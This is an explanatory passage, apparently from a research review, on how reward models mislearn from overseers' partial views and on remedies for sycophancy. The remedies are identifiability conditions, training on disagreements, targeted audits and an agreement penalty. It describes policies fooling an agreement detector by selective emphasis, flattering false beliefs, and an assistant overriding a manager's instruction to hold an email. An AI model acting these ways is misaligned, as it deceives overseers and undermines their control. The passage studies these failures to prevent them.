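With invented numbers, an overseer watching from the front gives 5 points because the hand seems to be both close to the ball and holding it. If $v_{\text{close}}$ and $v_{\text{hold}}$ are the values of those features, then

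$$v_{\text{close}} + v_{\text{hold}} = 5.$$

The 5 points the behaviour earned from the front don't show how much either feature is worth. From the side, the overseer can see that the hand is close to the ball but not holding it, and gives 1 point. So $v_{\text{close}} = 1$ and $v_{\text{hold}} = 4$, and the behaviour was really worth 1 point.

Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the overseer's beliefs vary enough to determine the value of every possible combination of features. But a developer would need to know what the overseer believes and which features matter to them. Lang and Forré suggest approximating both with a large AI model's internal representations, but their paper includes no experiments. In the refund case, a simple first step would be to record whether the manager had opened the ledger.

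### Training on disagreements

A more direct remedy is to train on cases where the overseer is wrong, using correct labels. Lie-detector-assisted labelling does this in an artificial setting. Shapira and colleagues' analysis suggests concentrating on pairs in which one answer repeats the user's mistake and the other corrects it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking each type of claim separately and giving some types more weight, but they didn't train a reward model on the rebalanced data.

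Random audits would find many of these cases slowly. In the invented example about confident answers, 44% of the approved confident answers are false, compared with 9% of the approved plain ones, so experts would find nearly five times as many missed errors per check by auditing the confident answers than the plain ones. They should still check some plain answers at random, in case reviewers have a blind spot that nobody suspects.

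A few corrected labels may sometimes be enough, as they were for justified refusals in the WildReward experiment. It isn't clear that this would work as well for honesty, which covers a much wider range of situations.

### Separate scores for honesty and deference

A single score can hide a trade-off between telling the truth and pleasing the overseer. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement is

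$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

In the earlier case where agreeing answers always scored 1 point higher, the penalty is 1 point, so the probability of agreeing stays at 30%. The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove what was already there.

Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty but didn't test it. They cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-$n$ selection. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and identify false beliefs. A policy could learn to fool the detector, for example by supporting a mistake through selective emphasis instead of stating it.

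Nobody seems to have trained separate scores for honesty and deference and then optimised a policy against both. Nayebi's five scores separate the two in theory, but training them would still require suitable labels. A correction often combines an instruction with a claim about the facts, so labellers would have to judge the model's response to each separately.

Suppose the manager tells the assistant to hold an email because a refund hasn't gone out, but the ledger shows that it has. The assistant could respond in several ways:

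| Response | Honesty | Deference |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the email and says the ledger shows the payment | Good | Good |
| Holds the email and says the manager is right about the payment | Bad | Good |
| Sends the email and says the ledger shows the payment | Good | Bad |

A penalty on agreement should apply to the false statement about the payment, not to the decision to hold the email. If the penalty covered both, the assistant could learn to disobey managers whenever it thought they were wrong.
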